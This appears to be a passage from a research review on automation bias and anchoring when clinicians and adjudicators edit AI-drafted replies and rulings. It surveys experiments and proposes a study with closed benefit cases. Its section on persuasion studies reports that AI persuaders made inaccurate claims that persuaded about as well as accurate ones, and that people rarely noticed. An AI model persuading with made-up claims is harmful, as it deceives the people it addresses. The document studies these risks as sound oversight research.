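Hospitals have better records of how people use drafts, because their software logs each step. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* covers 75 health professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024. They used 19.4% of drafts overall, and use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its instructions to the model. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

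The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. The usage rate therefore depends on whether it is a share of replies sent or of drafts written. If staff answer 200 of 1,000 messages and start from the draft in 40 of them, they used a draft for 20% of their replies, but used only 4% of the drafts.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) measured how much clinicians changed the drafts they used. Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, sent 919 replies. For each message, the software showed a draft by GPT-4, and the clinician chose whether to start from it or from a blank page.

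Clinicians started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies (58%). The researchers compared the words in each draft with the words in the reply. In 302 of the 529, the match was below 10%, and they treated the clinician as having discarded most of the draft. Clinicians kept a substantial part of the draft in the other 227, about a quarter of all replies, and the typical reply in this group contained 86% of the draft's words. Replies written from a blank page contained 16%, because any two messages about the same illness will share some words.

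The 86% is partly a product of the method, because the researchers set aside the replies that matched the draft least and then measured the similarity of the rest. They may also have sorted the replies inaccurately. By their other measure, 58% of the words in the typical "discarded" draft appeared in the reply. For a draft of 50 words, that would be 29 words in a reply of about 37, which is hard to reconcile with a match below 10%.

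Even a reply that keeps much of a draft can change the advice. In one example from the study, the draft advised a patient who had recently had norovirus that the virus can remain in the stool for three weeks, and to wait until that period had passed before sending a sample. The clinician advised waiting four weeks and added what would happen if the result was high. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues take the amount of editing as a sign of safe use, but they did not check whether the drafts contained errors or whether clinicians corrected them. In the simulations with planted errors, many physicians edited faulty drafts without fixing the errors.

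Clinicians who kept much of a draft took about as long overall as those who started from a blank page. They wrote faster (74 seconds compared with 88) but took longer to begin (53 seconds compared with 34). Perhaps those who chose a blank page already knew what they wanted to say.

### Selection in usage data

People choose which drafts to use, and they are more likely to choose drafts they already agree with. In all of these logs, this selection can make a draft's influence look larger or smaller than it is.

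Suppose a clinician receives 100 messages, each with a draft reply. Without the drafts, she would have given roughly the same advice as the draft in 40 cases and different advice in 60. She sends those 40 drafts with a few words changed and writes the other 60 replies herself. The log shows that she kept most of the text whenever she used a draft, but the drafts have not changed her advice to anyone.

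Suppose a colleague uses only 20 of her 100 drafts but reads all of them. In 15 of the 80 cases where she starts from a blank page, she would have asked the patient to come in, but the draft explained the symptoms so reassuringly that she doesn't. Her log shows low use and little similarity, and it counts these 15 replies as independent work. The drafts influence her far more than they influence the first clinician, although someone reading the logs would conclude the opposite.

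The drafts could have influenced the Groningen clinicians even when they started from a blank page, because the software showed them the draft first. Their blank-page replies are therefore not a true no-draft group, and the 16% overlap may partly reflect the drafts' influence. Likewise, a low usage rate in New York does not show that the drafts had no effect on the other replies, so low use may understate anchoring. High similarity in logs, by contrast, probably overstates it.

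Hospitals could still learn from their logs by looking for times when the drafts changed for reasons unrelated to the patients, as they did after the New York health system's new instructions. If the new drafts more often included advice to book an appointment, and the staff's replies then did too, including those written from scratch, that would be evidence of influence. Randomly hiding the draft for some messages would be a stronger test, because it would also rule out the effects of other changes that happened at the same time.

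Selection probably affects court records as well. Rodriguez asks for a draft only when he has already decided and knows the area of law well, and Los Angeles has limited its pilot to certain motions. Judges may rarely change the outcome of such drafts, but that would be weak evidence about harder cases. A referee who gets a draft in every file does not choose when to use one, so her record would include difficult cases for which these judges might never have requested a draft.

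## Experiments on reducing a draft's influence

An agency that puts a draft in every file can try to limit the draft's influence by changing when referees see it, how closely they examine it, what it contains, or how good it is. General warnings had no visible effect in the co-writing experiments. Training changed what Pakistani judges asked their chatbot for, but nobody measured whether it changed how far they followed the answers. Researchers have tested several other measures, mostly on members of the public who judged short verdicts or suggestions rather than editing rulings.

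### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A referee who reaches her own view of a case before she opens the draft can compare the draft with that view. Agudo and colleagues tested whether judging first helps in two experiments that imitate RisCanvi, the risk-rating system for prisoners in Catalonia.

In the first experiment, 150 Spanish adults judged three criminal cases: a homicide, a case of threats and a trespass. The seven witness statements in each case all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, although two were somewhat ambiguous. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Seventy-six participants saw the AI's verdict, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment on a separate screen. The other 74 gave their own judgment first, then saw the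 verdict and confirmed or modified it.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and nine cases, three of them with a wrong verdict. The researchers dropped the ambiguous statements and asked people to give their own judgments as a guilt rating from 0 to 100. The table covers only the cases in which the AI was wrong.

| Result when the AI was wrong | AI verdict first | Own judgment first |
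|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: own judgment correct | 37% | 66% |
| Experiment 1: followed the AI when confirming or modifying | 20% | 14% |
| Experiment 1: correct when confirming or modifying | 34% | 43% |
| Experiment 2: average guilt rating when witnesses suggested innocence | 28 | 18 |
| Experiment 2: average guilt rating when witnesses suggested guilt | 71 | 80 |
| Experiment 2: followed the AI in at least one of three cases | 24% | 21% |
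| Experiment 2: correct in all three cases when confirming or modifying | 30% | 31% |

Unsurprisingly, people who judged before seeing the wrong verdict gave better judgments of their own. The later decision to confirm or modify the verdict matters more, because that is the one an official signs. The two groups' accuracy in that decision did not differ detectably in either experiment (p = 0.26 and p = 0.77). In the first experiment, 49 of the 74 people who judged first were right before they saw the wrong verdict, but only 32 were right afterwards.

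Few people adopted the wrong verdict outright, but by subtraction, 67 of the 150 participants in the first experiment chose the middle answer, "medium". Some would have been unsure anyway, but the verdict seems to have made others doubt a correct answer. A referee who must allow or deny a claim has no middle option, so a similar doubt might reverse her ruling or make no difference to it.

These results don't rule out a useful benefit, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in final accuracy in the first experiment runs from about −7 to 25 percentage points. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants were more accurate when they made their own prediction before seeing an algorithm's than when they saw the algorithm's first or not at all. However, the radiation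 oncologists in Boston had already answered the same messages, and their edited replies still closely resembled GPT-4's drafts.

We don't know whether people who commit to an answer also reject good advice more often, because Agudo and colleagues compared final decisions only for cases with a wrong verdict.

For an agency, the main drawback of this measure is the extra time it takes. A referee who decides first has to read the whole file without help, although she arguably should do that anyway. The participants were laypeople, and only 12 of the 150 in the first experiment had worked or studied in the field of justice.

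Agudo and colleagues suggest going further, with a person making the decision, the AI offering a second opinion, and an auditor or committee examining any disagreement. In the earlier invented agency, where drafts are right in 90% of 1,000 files and the referee in 80%, with independent errors, the auditor or committee would have to review 260 files and would still never see the 20 in which both were wrong. RisCanvi has almost the opposite rule. When an official changes a rating, a different person has to validate the change, which presumably makes disagreeing more work than agreeing.

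### Practising without the system

An agency could instead have referees decide some cases without drafts, so that they keep their skills. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, once the labels appeared, people who had first worked alone made as many errors on the difficult images as those who had started with the labels. Vicente and Matute had expected this kind of practice to protect people from the faulty system. About 81% of participants said afterwards that they had detected mistakes in the system's recommendations, but noticing them did not help much.

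In the second experiment, which had 199 participants, people again kept making the system's errors after the labels were removed. They got 18% of the difficult images wrong, compared with 5% for people who had never seen labels. The effect extended to five new images with equal numbers of cells of each colour, for which the rule participants had learned gave no answer. The group that had used the labels put an average of 2.9 of the five in the category that matched the system's earlier errors, compared with 2.2 for the other group.

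A mistake in a drafting tool could affect rulings that nobody used the tool to write. If drafts regularly treat text messages as improper notice, a referee may apply that rule even on days when she works without a draft. Her rulings on those days would then not reliably show her unaided judgment, and the agency would still have lost the time that drafts save.

The participants were students and online volunteers who had learned one rule a few minutes earlier. A referee with years of experience has more knowledge to check a draft against. Practice also differs from deciding the same case first, because it doesn't give her an answer to that case.

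### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a step in a procedure that makes people think before they go on, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people in the United States. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with one that had a similar flavour and fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI system made suggestions, 75% of which were right.

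Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or choose an answer before seeing it. In the last condition, people worked without the AI.

In cases where the AI was wrong, people working alone picked the right ingredient to remove 49% of the time. This fell to 8% with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs, so the forcing designs recovered a little less than half of the loss. People followed the wrong suggestion in 64% of cases with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs.

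Agudo and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for judging first. But Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so judging first may have worked no better than a 30-second wait.

Across all questions, people picked the right ingredient about equally often with the forcing designs (57%) and the ordinary ones (56%). Since people did better with the forcing designs when the AI was wrong, they probably did slightly worse with them when it was right (67% compared with 72%, by a rough calculation). This difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, the value of a forcing design depends on how often the AI is wrong.

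Suppose an agency's drafts are wrong in 50 of 1,000 files. With the same gains and losses, its referees would get about 10 more of those 50 files right and about 48 fewer of the other 950, so the agency would issue more wrong rulings overall. Referees would probably do better than this, because they should lose less by thinking for themselves than people who find the right ingredient only half the time. Still, an agency should count both the good and the bad drafts that its referees reject.

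Buçinca and colleagues say that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, though the differences in average ratings were small. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 vs. 2.64), slightly less trustworthy (3.72 vs. 3.91) and slightly less appealing to use often (3.62 vs. 3.78). Only the difference in complexity was statistically significant. They also found that people who trusted or liked a system less did better when it was wrong. The more demanding designs may have put people off, or people who caught the system's mistakes may have thought less of it.

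The forcing designs may also help some people more than others. The researchers measured how much each participant enjoyed mentally demanding activities. Among those who enjoyed them most, the share who got both ingredients right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups clearly benefited on the simpler task of finding the ingredient to remove.

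The participants were not professionals, and the researchers chose a task about food partly because judges and clinicians are hard and expensive to recruit. They cite research on diagnosis in which measures like checklists and pauses improved clinicians' accuracy more than teaching them about common errors did. That research involved professionals, but they were not editing drafts.

### Asking questions about a model's draft

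Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing questions on AI-written text. They gave 214 people in Britain and the United States five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

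Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, completed their group's task, and then rated both again and wrote feedback. One group chose a step in the plan and said what the model must have assumed. Another identified the most important step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a control group just clicked a button to proceed.

In the warehouse worker's case, the question about assumptions might lead the referee to see that "gave no proper notice" assumes either that he sent no message or that a text message doesn't count. The what-if question might make her consider whether the denial would still be justified if his notice was proper.

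People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions was the most effective at reducing overreliance, but the comparison with the control group does not show that it reduced overreliance at all.

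In their statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, people who answered the question about assumptions had lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002), although they ranked highest in the raw figures. The model also shows higher accuracy on the tasks with planted errors, where the raw figures show lower accuracy. Both contradictions would disappear if the researchers had coded accuracy the wrong way round in the model, and the result would then favour the question about assumptions. Without a correction or a replication, this experiment is weak evidence for either view.

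The questions did not measurably increase people's mental workload, so adding them may place little extra burden on staff. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, although people who answered it accepted more faulty drafts. An agency that chose between such questions by asking its staff which they preferred could easily choose the wrong one.

The participants came from many occupations and gave feedback on the drafts without editing them. Measures that flag a particular recommendation have somewhat better evidence from professionals. In the trial with 72 physicians, those who saw traffic-light ratings and accuracy figures did better than those who didn't. An agency could have a second model rate each finding in a draft, but a referee might then stop checking the findings rated green.

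### Changing what the draft contains

A drafting tool could set out the facts and the law but leave the outcome blank, so that the referee would have to decide before she could finish the ruling. The hiring experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some indirect support for this design, since its suggestions didn't recommend any candidate and barely changed whom people hired. But the experiment didn't compare them with suggestions that did recommend someone.

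Removing the outcome also leaves the draft's framing and omissions in place, and these can be enough to lead the referee towards a denial. An experimenter could measure how much the outcome and the reasons for it add by giving some referees complete drafts and others the same drafts without those parts. If the draft effect were 21 percentage points with the complete drafts and 8 with the shortened ones, the outcome and its reasons would account for 13 points and the rest of the text for 8. With shortened drafts, the agency would lose some of the time the tool saves, because referees would have to write the reasons themselves, and these are often the slowest part to write.

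Another possibility is to give each referee two drafts, one that allows the claim and one that denies it. Neither is then the default, and she sees an argument for each side. But she has twice as much to read, and the draft she opens first may influence her more, so the agency should randomize the order. Two drafts could also make an easy case look close. If 95 of 100 referees would correctly deny a claim on their own, a fluent draft that allows it could persuade some of them to allow it. And if a tool writes both drafts from a transcript that doesn't include the worker's message, the message may be missing from both.

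An agency could also keep the single draft and ask the referee to list reasons why it might be wrong. Asking people to "consider the opposite" in this way reduced the influence of anchors on the experts whom Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested, but those anchors were numbers. A referee would need to find arguments against a reasoned text, and the best ones may be in exhibits that the draft doesn't mention. Ghosh and colleagues tested a similar what-if question, and it did no better than a button.

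The instruction would add a few minutes to each case, but after several hundred cases a referee might write the same two reasons every time. An agency could check for this by leaving a known fact out of a few drafts and seeing whether she lists it.

### Improving the draft itself

The measures described so far try to change what referees do with a draft. An agency can also try to make the draft less biased. Human judges have to justify their decisions in terms of legal doctrine, the established rules and tests that courts use to apply the law, and this may limit how far they can follow their own politics. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, tested whether the same requirement restrains a language model.

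The researchers used 13 European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of assembly. Seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, received the court's short summary of the facts, decided whether the country had violated the right, and gave reasons. The researchers then compared these decisions with the court's own.

With only the summary, the models agreed with the court 73% of the time. Adding an explanation of the court's legal test to the instructions raised agreement by 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Letting software search the court's official guide for relevant passages raised it by 7 points, and providing a map of the guide's legal concepts and how they relate raised it by 14. Combining the passages and the map into an outline of the questions to answer raised it by 23 points, to about 96%.

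This suggests that an agency may achieve little by telling a drafting tool to follow the legal test, and may achieve more by giving it the relevant rules in an organised form. But more legal material did not always help. When set to reason at length, GPT-5 agreed with the court on average in 11 of the 13 cases without the guide and in only 7 with the passages from it.

Some of the gains may also come from information about the answers. The guide is a 2025 edition and may discuss some of the 13 cases. GPT-5, which prepared the outline for every model, may have some of the decisions in its training data. Engel and colleagues included two models whose training data predate all 13 decisions to limit this problem, but those models received the same guide and outline as the others.

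Agreement with a court is also an indirect measure of bias, because if the court leans towards governments, a model that copies it perfectly will lean the same way. The models worked from a neutral summary, not from the parties' filings, so the experiment does not test whether a party can sway the draft by writing more. For an agency, the main burden is building a guide to its own law and keeping it up to date, because an outdated rule in the guide could appear in every draft. No judge or other human editor took part, so the experiment cannot show how much the drafts would influence one.

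Reducing bias in drafts and reducing editors' anchoring to them are different remedies. Suppose again that 5% of drafts propose the wrong disposition and 21% of referees sign whatever they receive, so that drafts cause about 10 wrong rulings in every 1,000. If better drafting cuts the share of wrong drafts to 2%, the number falls to about 4. If the agency instead halves the share of referees who sign whatever they receive, it falls to about 5. The totals are similar, but with better drafting alone, a worker whose draft is wrong is no more likely than before to have a referee who notices.

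The first agency's gain is also less secure, because its referees will see wrong drafts less often and may check drafts less carefully. If the share who sign whatever they receive rises from 21% to 50%, the agency will be back at 10 wrong rulings in every 1,000. The remaining wrong drafts may also be harder to spot, because a tool with a good guide to the law will cite the right rule even when it has the facts wrong. In the warehouse worker's case, it could state the test for proper notice correctly and still deny his claim, because the message on his phone never reached the file.

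## How far the findings carry over to adjudicators revising draft rulings

None of the experiments described so far gave an official a full case file and a draft with a proposed outcome, then asked for a signed ruling. How far their results apply to adjudicators depends on how each difference between the experiments and adjudicators' work would change the draft effect, which is the gap in outcomes between editors who receive opposite drafts. The table gives a best guess of how each difference would change the effect, relative to the effect on the members of the public who took part in most of the experiments.

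| What is different for adjudicators | Likely change in the draft effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Smaller | Fairly good, mostly from medicine |
| They heard the case | Smaller | Indirect |
| They must give reasons | The same or larger, if the draft supplies the reasons | Experiments on judges, without AI |
| Someone may appeal | About the same | One weak experiment |
| Caseload targets | Larger | A court audit, but experiments disagree |
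| Discretionary questions | Larger | Indirect |
| The draft states the disposition | Larger | No direct test |
| The draft comes from their own agency | Probably larger | Indirect |
| Months of use | Unclear | Laboratory and field results conflict |
| Stronger models | Larger for each wrong draft, but fewer wrong drafts | Persuasion experiments |

### Expertise and the hearing

Expertise probably reduces the draft effect without removing it. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, though less often than inexperienced ones.

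People also learn less from experience when they don't see how their decisions turned out. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, lay people who predicted reoffending did considerably worse in studies that gave them no immediate feedback. A referee usually finds out that a ruling was wrong only if someone appeals and wins.

A referee who has heard the witnesses also has an impression of the case before the draft arrives, so the draft would have to change her view instead of forming it. That earlier impression should help, although the people who judged criminal cases before seeing an AI verdict did not make detectably better final decisions. Hearing witnesses can't help officials who decide from paper files alone, and it will help less if the draft arrives weeks after the hearing.

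Adjudicators who judge independently of the draft can still be wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Judges were most likely to release high-risk people when the current charge was minor, apparently because the charge was so noticeable. A confident witness could mislead a referee in a similar way.

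### The duty to give reasons

Written reasons should be a safeguard. Katz and Zamir (2025) explain in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving* that people expect writing reasons, and being accountable for them, to make judges deliberate more and follow the law more strictly.

Experiments on Chinese judges suggest that how far the findings carry over depends on who writes the reasons, and when. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, gave judges material that made them feel negatively towards a defendant. The material had significantly less influence on judges who had to write their reasons before deciding than on those who decided straight away. A compulsory period of deliberation had a similar effect. But when someone else wrote the reasons, as law clerks often do for judges, the judges' biases became stronger.

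For the dissertation *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), Liu ran experiments with 184 judges, using deliberately close cases. In one, a poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle hit someone, who spent 56 days in hospital. The law required him to pay more than he could easily afford, and the judges had to decide whether to reduce the amount. Judges who wrote their reasons first were more inclined to follow the law than those who gave the verdict first.

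These experiments are bad news for draft rulings, because a draft supplies the reasons that the adjudicator would otherwise write. The comparison is inexact, because the bias in the delegation experiment came from the judge's own feelings, while a draft that arrives before the referee has a view supplies a conclusion as well. The result applies more directly to a practice that Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, describe in a Chinese court, where judges decide on an outcome and then ask a language model to justify it. The draft effect there could be close to zero, because the draft always matches the judge's decision, but the judge's own mistakes could become harder to notice.

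A ruling's written reasons do not reliably show what led to the outcome. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges may use various legal techniques to justify decisions that improper factors have influenced. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study of trademark cases in which federal courts claimed to weigh up to thirteen factors but seemed to rely on two. A referee who followed a draft because she was tired could therefore sign a ruling with reasons that look sound.

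### Appeals and caseloads

The prospect of an appeal might make adjudicators check drafts more carefully, but there is little evidence that it does. In one of the dissertation experiments, Liu told some judges that law students would discuss their decisions, and these judges decided no differently from the others. The discussion would be anonymous, though, so this was much milder scrutiny than an appeal.

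The possibility of an appeal could even make a draft more attractive to a referee, because she may make a mistake in writing her own reasons that a higher body notices. Appeals are also unlikely in some kinds of case. For example, Worledge and colleagues report that defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection lawsuits in Los Angeles.

The same researchers provide the best evidence on caseloads. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes checking each request for a default judgment against more than a dozen legal requirements. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. In the researchers' experiment, law students had ten minutes per case. Without AI, they rejected eight of 11 cases with such defects, and with it they rejected nine.

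The court attorneys had no AI draft, but they started from a creditor's completed request, which similarly takes less work to approve than to reject. The comparison with students is imperfect, because the students also had an explicit checklist. Still, it suggests that experienced staff will let serious errors through if they have only four minutes to find them. In the pathology experiment, by contrast, time pressure did not detectably make automation bias more frequent. An agency that introduces drafts and then raises its targets probably increases the drafts' effect, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

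### The question and the proposed answer

If a question has a right answer, adjudicators who check the file should reach it whichever draft they receive, but on a discretionary question the file may support either outcome. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies that found extreme differences between judges in randomly assigned asylum and immigration cases. Where adjudicators disagree that much without a draft, a draft could change many outcomes without anyone making an identifiable mistake.

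A draft ruling that states the outcome should influence adjudicators more than the suggestions in the hiring experiment, which did not recommend any candidate. However, no experiment has compared the same draft ruling with and without its outcome.

The tool that Worledge and colleagues built is somewhere in between. It marks each legal requirement as satisfied or not and shows the passage in the file it relied on, but it doesn't propose a judgment. Students using it still accepted some wrong recommendations where unaided students would have got the answer right, but they caught most of its mistakes. Checking one date against one quoted passage is presumably easier than checking whether eight paragraphs justify a denial.

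### A draft from one's own agency

No study has tested whether adjudicators follow a draft more readily when their own agency supplies it, but the stated source of advice can matter a lot. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. They then saw another answer and could change their own. When an AI's answer differed from theirs, they switched 33% of the time if they knew it came from an AI and 17% if they were told it came from a person. When a person's answer differed from theirs, they switched 32% of the time if it was labelled as AI and 11% if it was labelled as human.

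An agency's name on a draft probably also makes referees defer to it more, since they may assume that the agency has tested the tool, and the agency sets their targets. In Maryland, judges' sentences followed official forms even when the forms contained mistakes. But some adjudicators see themselves as a check on their agency and might read its drafts more suspiciously than a clerk's.

### Months of use

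Glickman and Sharot also studied how people's own judgments change as they keep using an AI system. In each of the face experiment's 300 rounds, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The AI answered "sad" too often, for about 65% of sets of faces in a test where the true figure was 50%. Participants chose "sad" 49.9% of the time before they saw any of the AI's answers, 50.7% in their first block of rounds with it, and 61.4% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead did not shift detectably.

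In another experiment, participants estimated what share of moving dots went from left to right. A biased algorithm made their own estimates more biased, and an accurate one made them more accurate by about the same amount. But participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Referees might therefore learn from a good drafting tool, but they would be poor judges of whether a bad one had influenced them.

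One of the more promising remedies is for a referee to decide the case before opening the draft. This protects her from that draft, but her own view may already reflect several hundred earlier ones, which weakens the remedy.

The experiment also shows how a tool can acquire such a lean. The AI was trained on the answers of 50 people, who chose "sad" 53% of the time, and it greatly amplified their slight lean. When the researchers trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point lean, it reproduced that lean almost exactly. When they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it answered "sad" every time. A tool trained on an agency's past rulings might similarly amplify its referees' leanings where they disagree most. But the experiment used an image classifier, and a language model that drafts from instructions and legal texts may behave differently.

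In Glickman and Sharot's sessions, people made quick judgments about faces, with no reasons to write and nothing at stake. Over longer periods in the field, by contrast, Virginia's risk score came to influence judges less, and Pakistani judges used JudgeGPT less. People may learn a tool's bias while they use it heavily, but use it less once they have seen its mistakes. Months of use could therefore make the draft effect larger or smaller.

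### Models far stronger than GPT-3

The 2023 co-writing experiment used GPT-3. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved people's ratings about 13 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. The figure for elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and could win cash bonuses, was 8.3 points.

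The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders made things up.

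A draft ruling can also contain more findings than its reader has time to check, so a modern model could probably write a more convincing wrong draft than GPT-3. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test GPT-3, though, so their results don't show how much more persuasive models have become since then. They also told the AI to persuade, which an agency would not do, and their participants had no case file. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0), which suggests that expertise would help a little.

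When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is mildly reassuring for a referee's later cases, but she would be reading new drafts every day.

Stronger models should also make fewer mistakes, so the total number of wrong rulings could fall even if adjudicators became less likely to correct a wrong draft.

### Better protected or more exposed

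Adjudicators may well be better protected from a draft's influence than online participants. They know the law, have the file, often remember a hearing, and make decisions that affect real people. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that the risk tool's recommendations in the Wisconsin trial did not make decisions more accurate, as we would expect if they changed few decisions.

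This result is weaker support than it seems. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe the trial as an experiment on "a judge", so it may be little help in estimating how much judges differ. The judge also saw recommendations in some cases but not others. If seeing them changed how the judge handled the remaining cases, the two groups of cases would look more alike than they should. The original researchers tested for this and found no sign of it, but acknowledge that their test may have been too weak to detect it.

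Adjudicators may be more susceptible to a draft's influence than the people studied, partly because the draft supplies reasons they would otherwise have to write and may come from the agency that sets their targets. This argument is strongest in close cases, where more adjudicators could rule either way.

A rough calculation suggests that drafts change more outcomes in close cases than in easy ones. Suppose that adjudicators' leanings on a file follow a bell curve, and that opposite drafts push them 0.4 standard deviations apart, which was the gap in people's opinions in the 2023 co-writing experiment. If half of them would allow the claim without a draft, about 58% allow it with a draft in its favour and 42% with a draft against it, a gap of 16 points. If 95% would allow it without a draft, the figures are about 97% and 93%, a gap of only 4 points. This calculation leaves out automation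 bias. An adjudicator who never opens the file may sign a bad draft even in an easy case.

Judges may also ask AI for help more often when they are unsure, in cases where the model is more likely to fail. Nielsen and colleagues propose this hypothesis in the essay on interface design, based on a few examples. In one, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom spent "hours and hours (and hours)" on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping before he tried chatbots. Referees who get a draft in every file might likewise check it less when they feel unsure.

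Adjudicators are probably better protected from a draft's influence than online participants in routine cases, if they have time to open the file, but they may be no better protected in close cases.

### A late appeal

In an invented state, people have 15 days to appeal after the agency mails its decision. The agency mailed a decision on 3 March and received the claimant's appeal on 27 March. It decides such appeals without a hearing. The draft ruling correctly counts the appeal as nine days late and dismisses it, but doesn't mention that the claimant wrote on the appeal form, "I moved in February and told you." State law excuses a late appeal if the agency used an old address after the claimant had reported a new one.

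A draft should help adjudicators check the dates, and its influence there should be fairly harmless. In the Los Angeles experiment, students judged a similar requirement, whether a creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued within four years. Those with the assistant were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for those without it, and took 34% less time. If a draft wrongly said this appeal was filed on time, an adjudicator could also catch the error easily, because the two dates are on the first page of the file.

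Checking the address is riskier. Worledge and colleagues also asked students to check whether creditors had proved the debtor's last known address. The assistant raised accuracy from 85% to 92%, but mainly by reducing false alarms. Of 19 cases with a real defect, students with the assistant found 12 and students without it found 13. If referees respond in the same way, an agency's overall accuracy could rise without helping claimants who have a good excuse for a late appeal.

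Here the referee can't draw on her memory of a hearing, and her expertise helps only if she reads the form. If she has only four minutes, she may just check the dates and sign. A checklist item on whether the claimant reported a change of address might help.

### A disputed disability claim

A 54-year-old former hotel cleaner says back pain prevents her from sitting for more than 20 minutes. A scan shows moderate wear in her spine, which can be painful or painless. Her own doctor supports her claim, but the agency's doctor, who has only read her records, thinks she could do a desk job. She drives her grandson to school every morning, which takes four minutes. She stood up twice at the hearing, but the transcript doesn't record it. The draft denies her claim because her account of the pain is "not consistent with her daily activities", and it doesn't mention how long the drive takes.

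The file doesn't establish how much pain she is in, and experienced adjudicators could easily disagree about it. The rough calculation gave a draft effect of 16 points for this situation. A modern model could also write an equally convincing draft that allows the claim, with as many accurate findings and citations.

The adjudicator's main protection against the draft's influence is that she attended the hearing. She remembers the claimant standing up, and may wonder why the draft leaves it out. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi class demeanour as a noticeable but only weakly informative cue, so this memory may not lead her to a better decision. The length of the drive is stronger evidence against the draft's reasoning, but she will find it only if she goes back to the testimony.

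An appeal might not help the claimant either. If the reviewing body accepts any finding supported by enough evidence, it could uphold a denial on this file even though it could also have upheld an award.

### An experiment with closed cases

An experiment that would answer the main question would use real closed cases, so that no claimant's benefits depended on the result. An agency would remove the names from a set of old files, and a panel of experienced adjudicators would decide each one without a draft. The researchers would pick ten files on which the panel split roughly in half. They would also add a few routine files, analysed separately, so that participants didn't notice that the ten main files were all hard.

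A model then writes two drafts for each file, one for each disposition. They should be about the same length, and lawyers should check that neither invents evidence. For each participant and each file, a computer picks one at random. Participants can read the exhibits, listen to the hearing and change the draft however they like before signing. The researchers record the disposition, the edits, the time spent and the exhibits opened. They tell participants at the start that drafts may be wrong, but wait until afterwards to tell them that the conclusions were chosen at random. Revealing the random choice earlier would remove any influence that comes from trusting the agency.

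A standard approximation gives the number of decisions needed in each group:

n = 16p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average share of claims allowed, and d is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. The factor of 16 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a difference of 10 percentage points around an average of 50%, they need n = 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² = 400 decisions per group, or 800 in total.

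This assumes that decisions are independent, but some adjudicators are more generous than others, so decisions by the same person tend to be alike. If each person decides ten files and the correlation between decisions by the same person is 0.05, the researchers should multiply n by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45. They would then need 580 decisions per group, or 1,160 in total, from 116 adjudicators. If each file took three hours, that would be about 3,500 hours of work.

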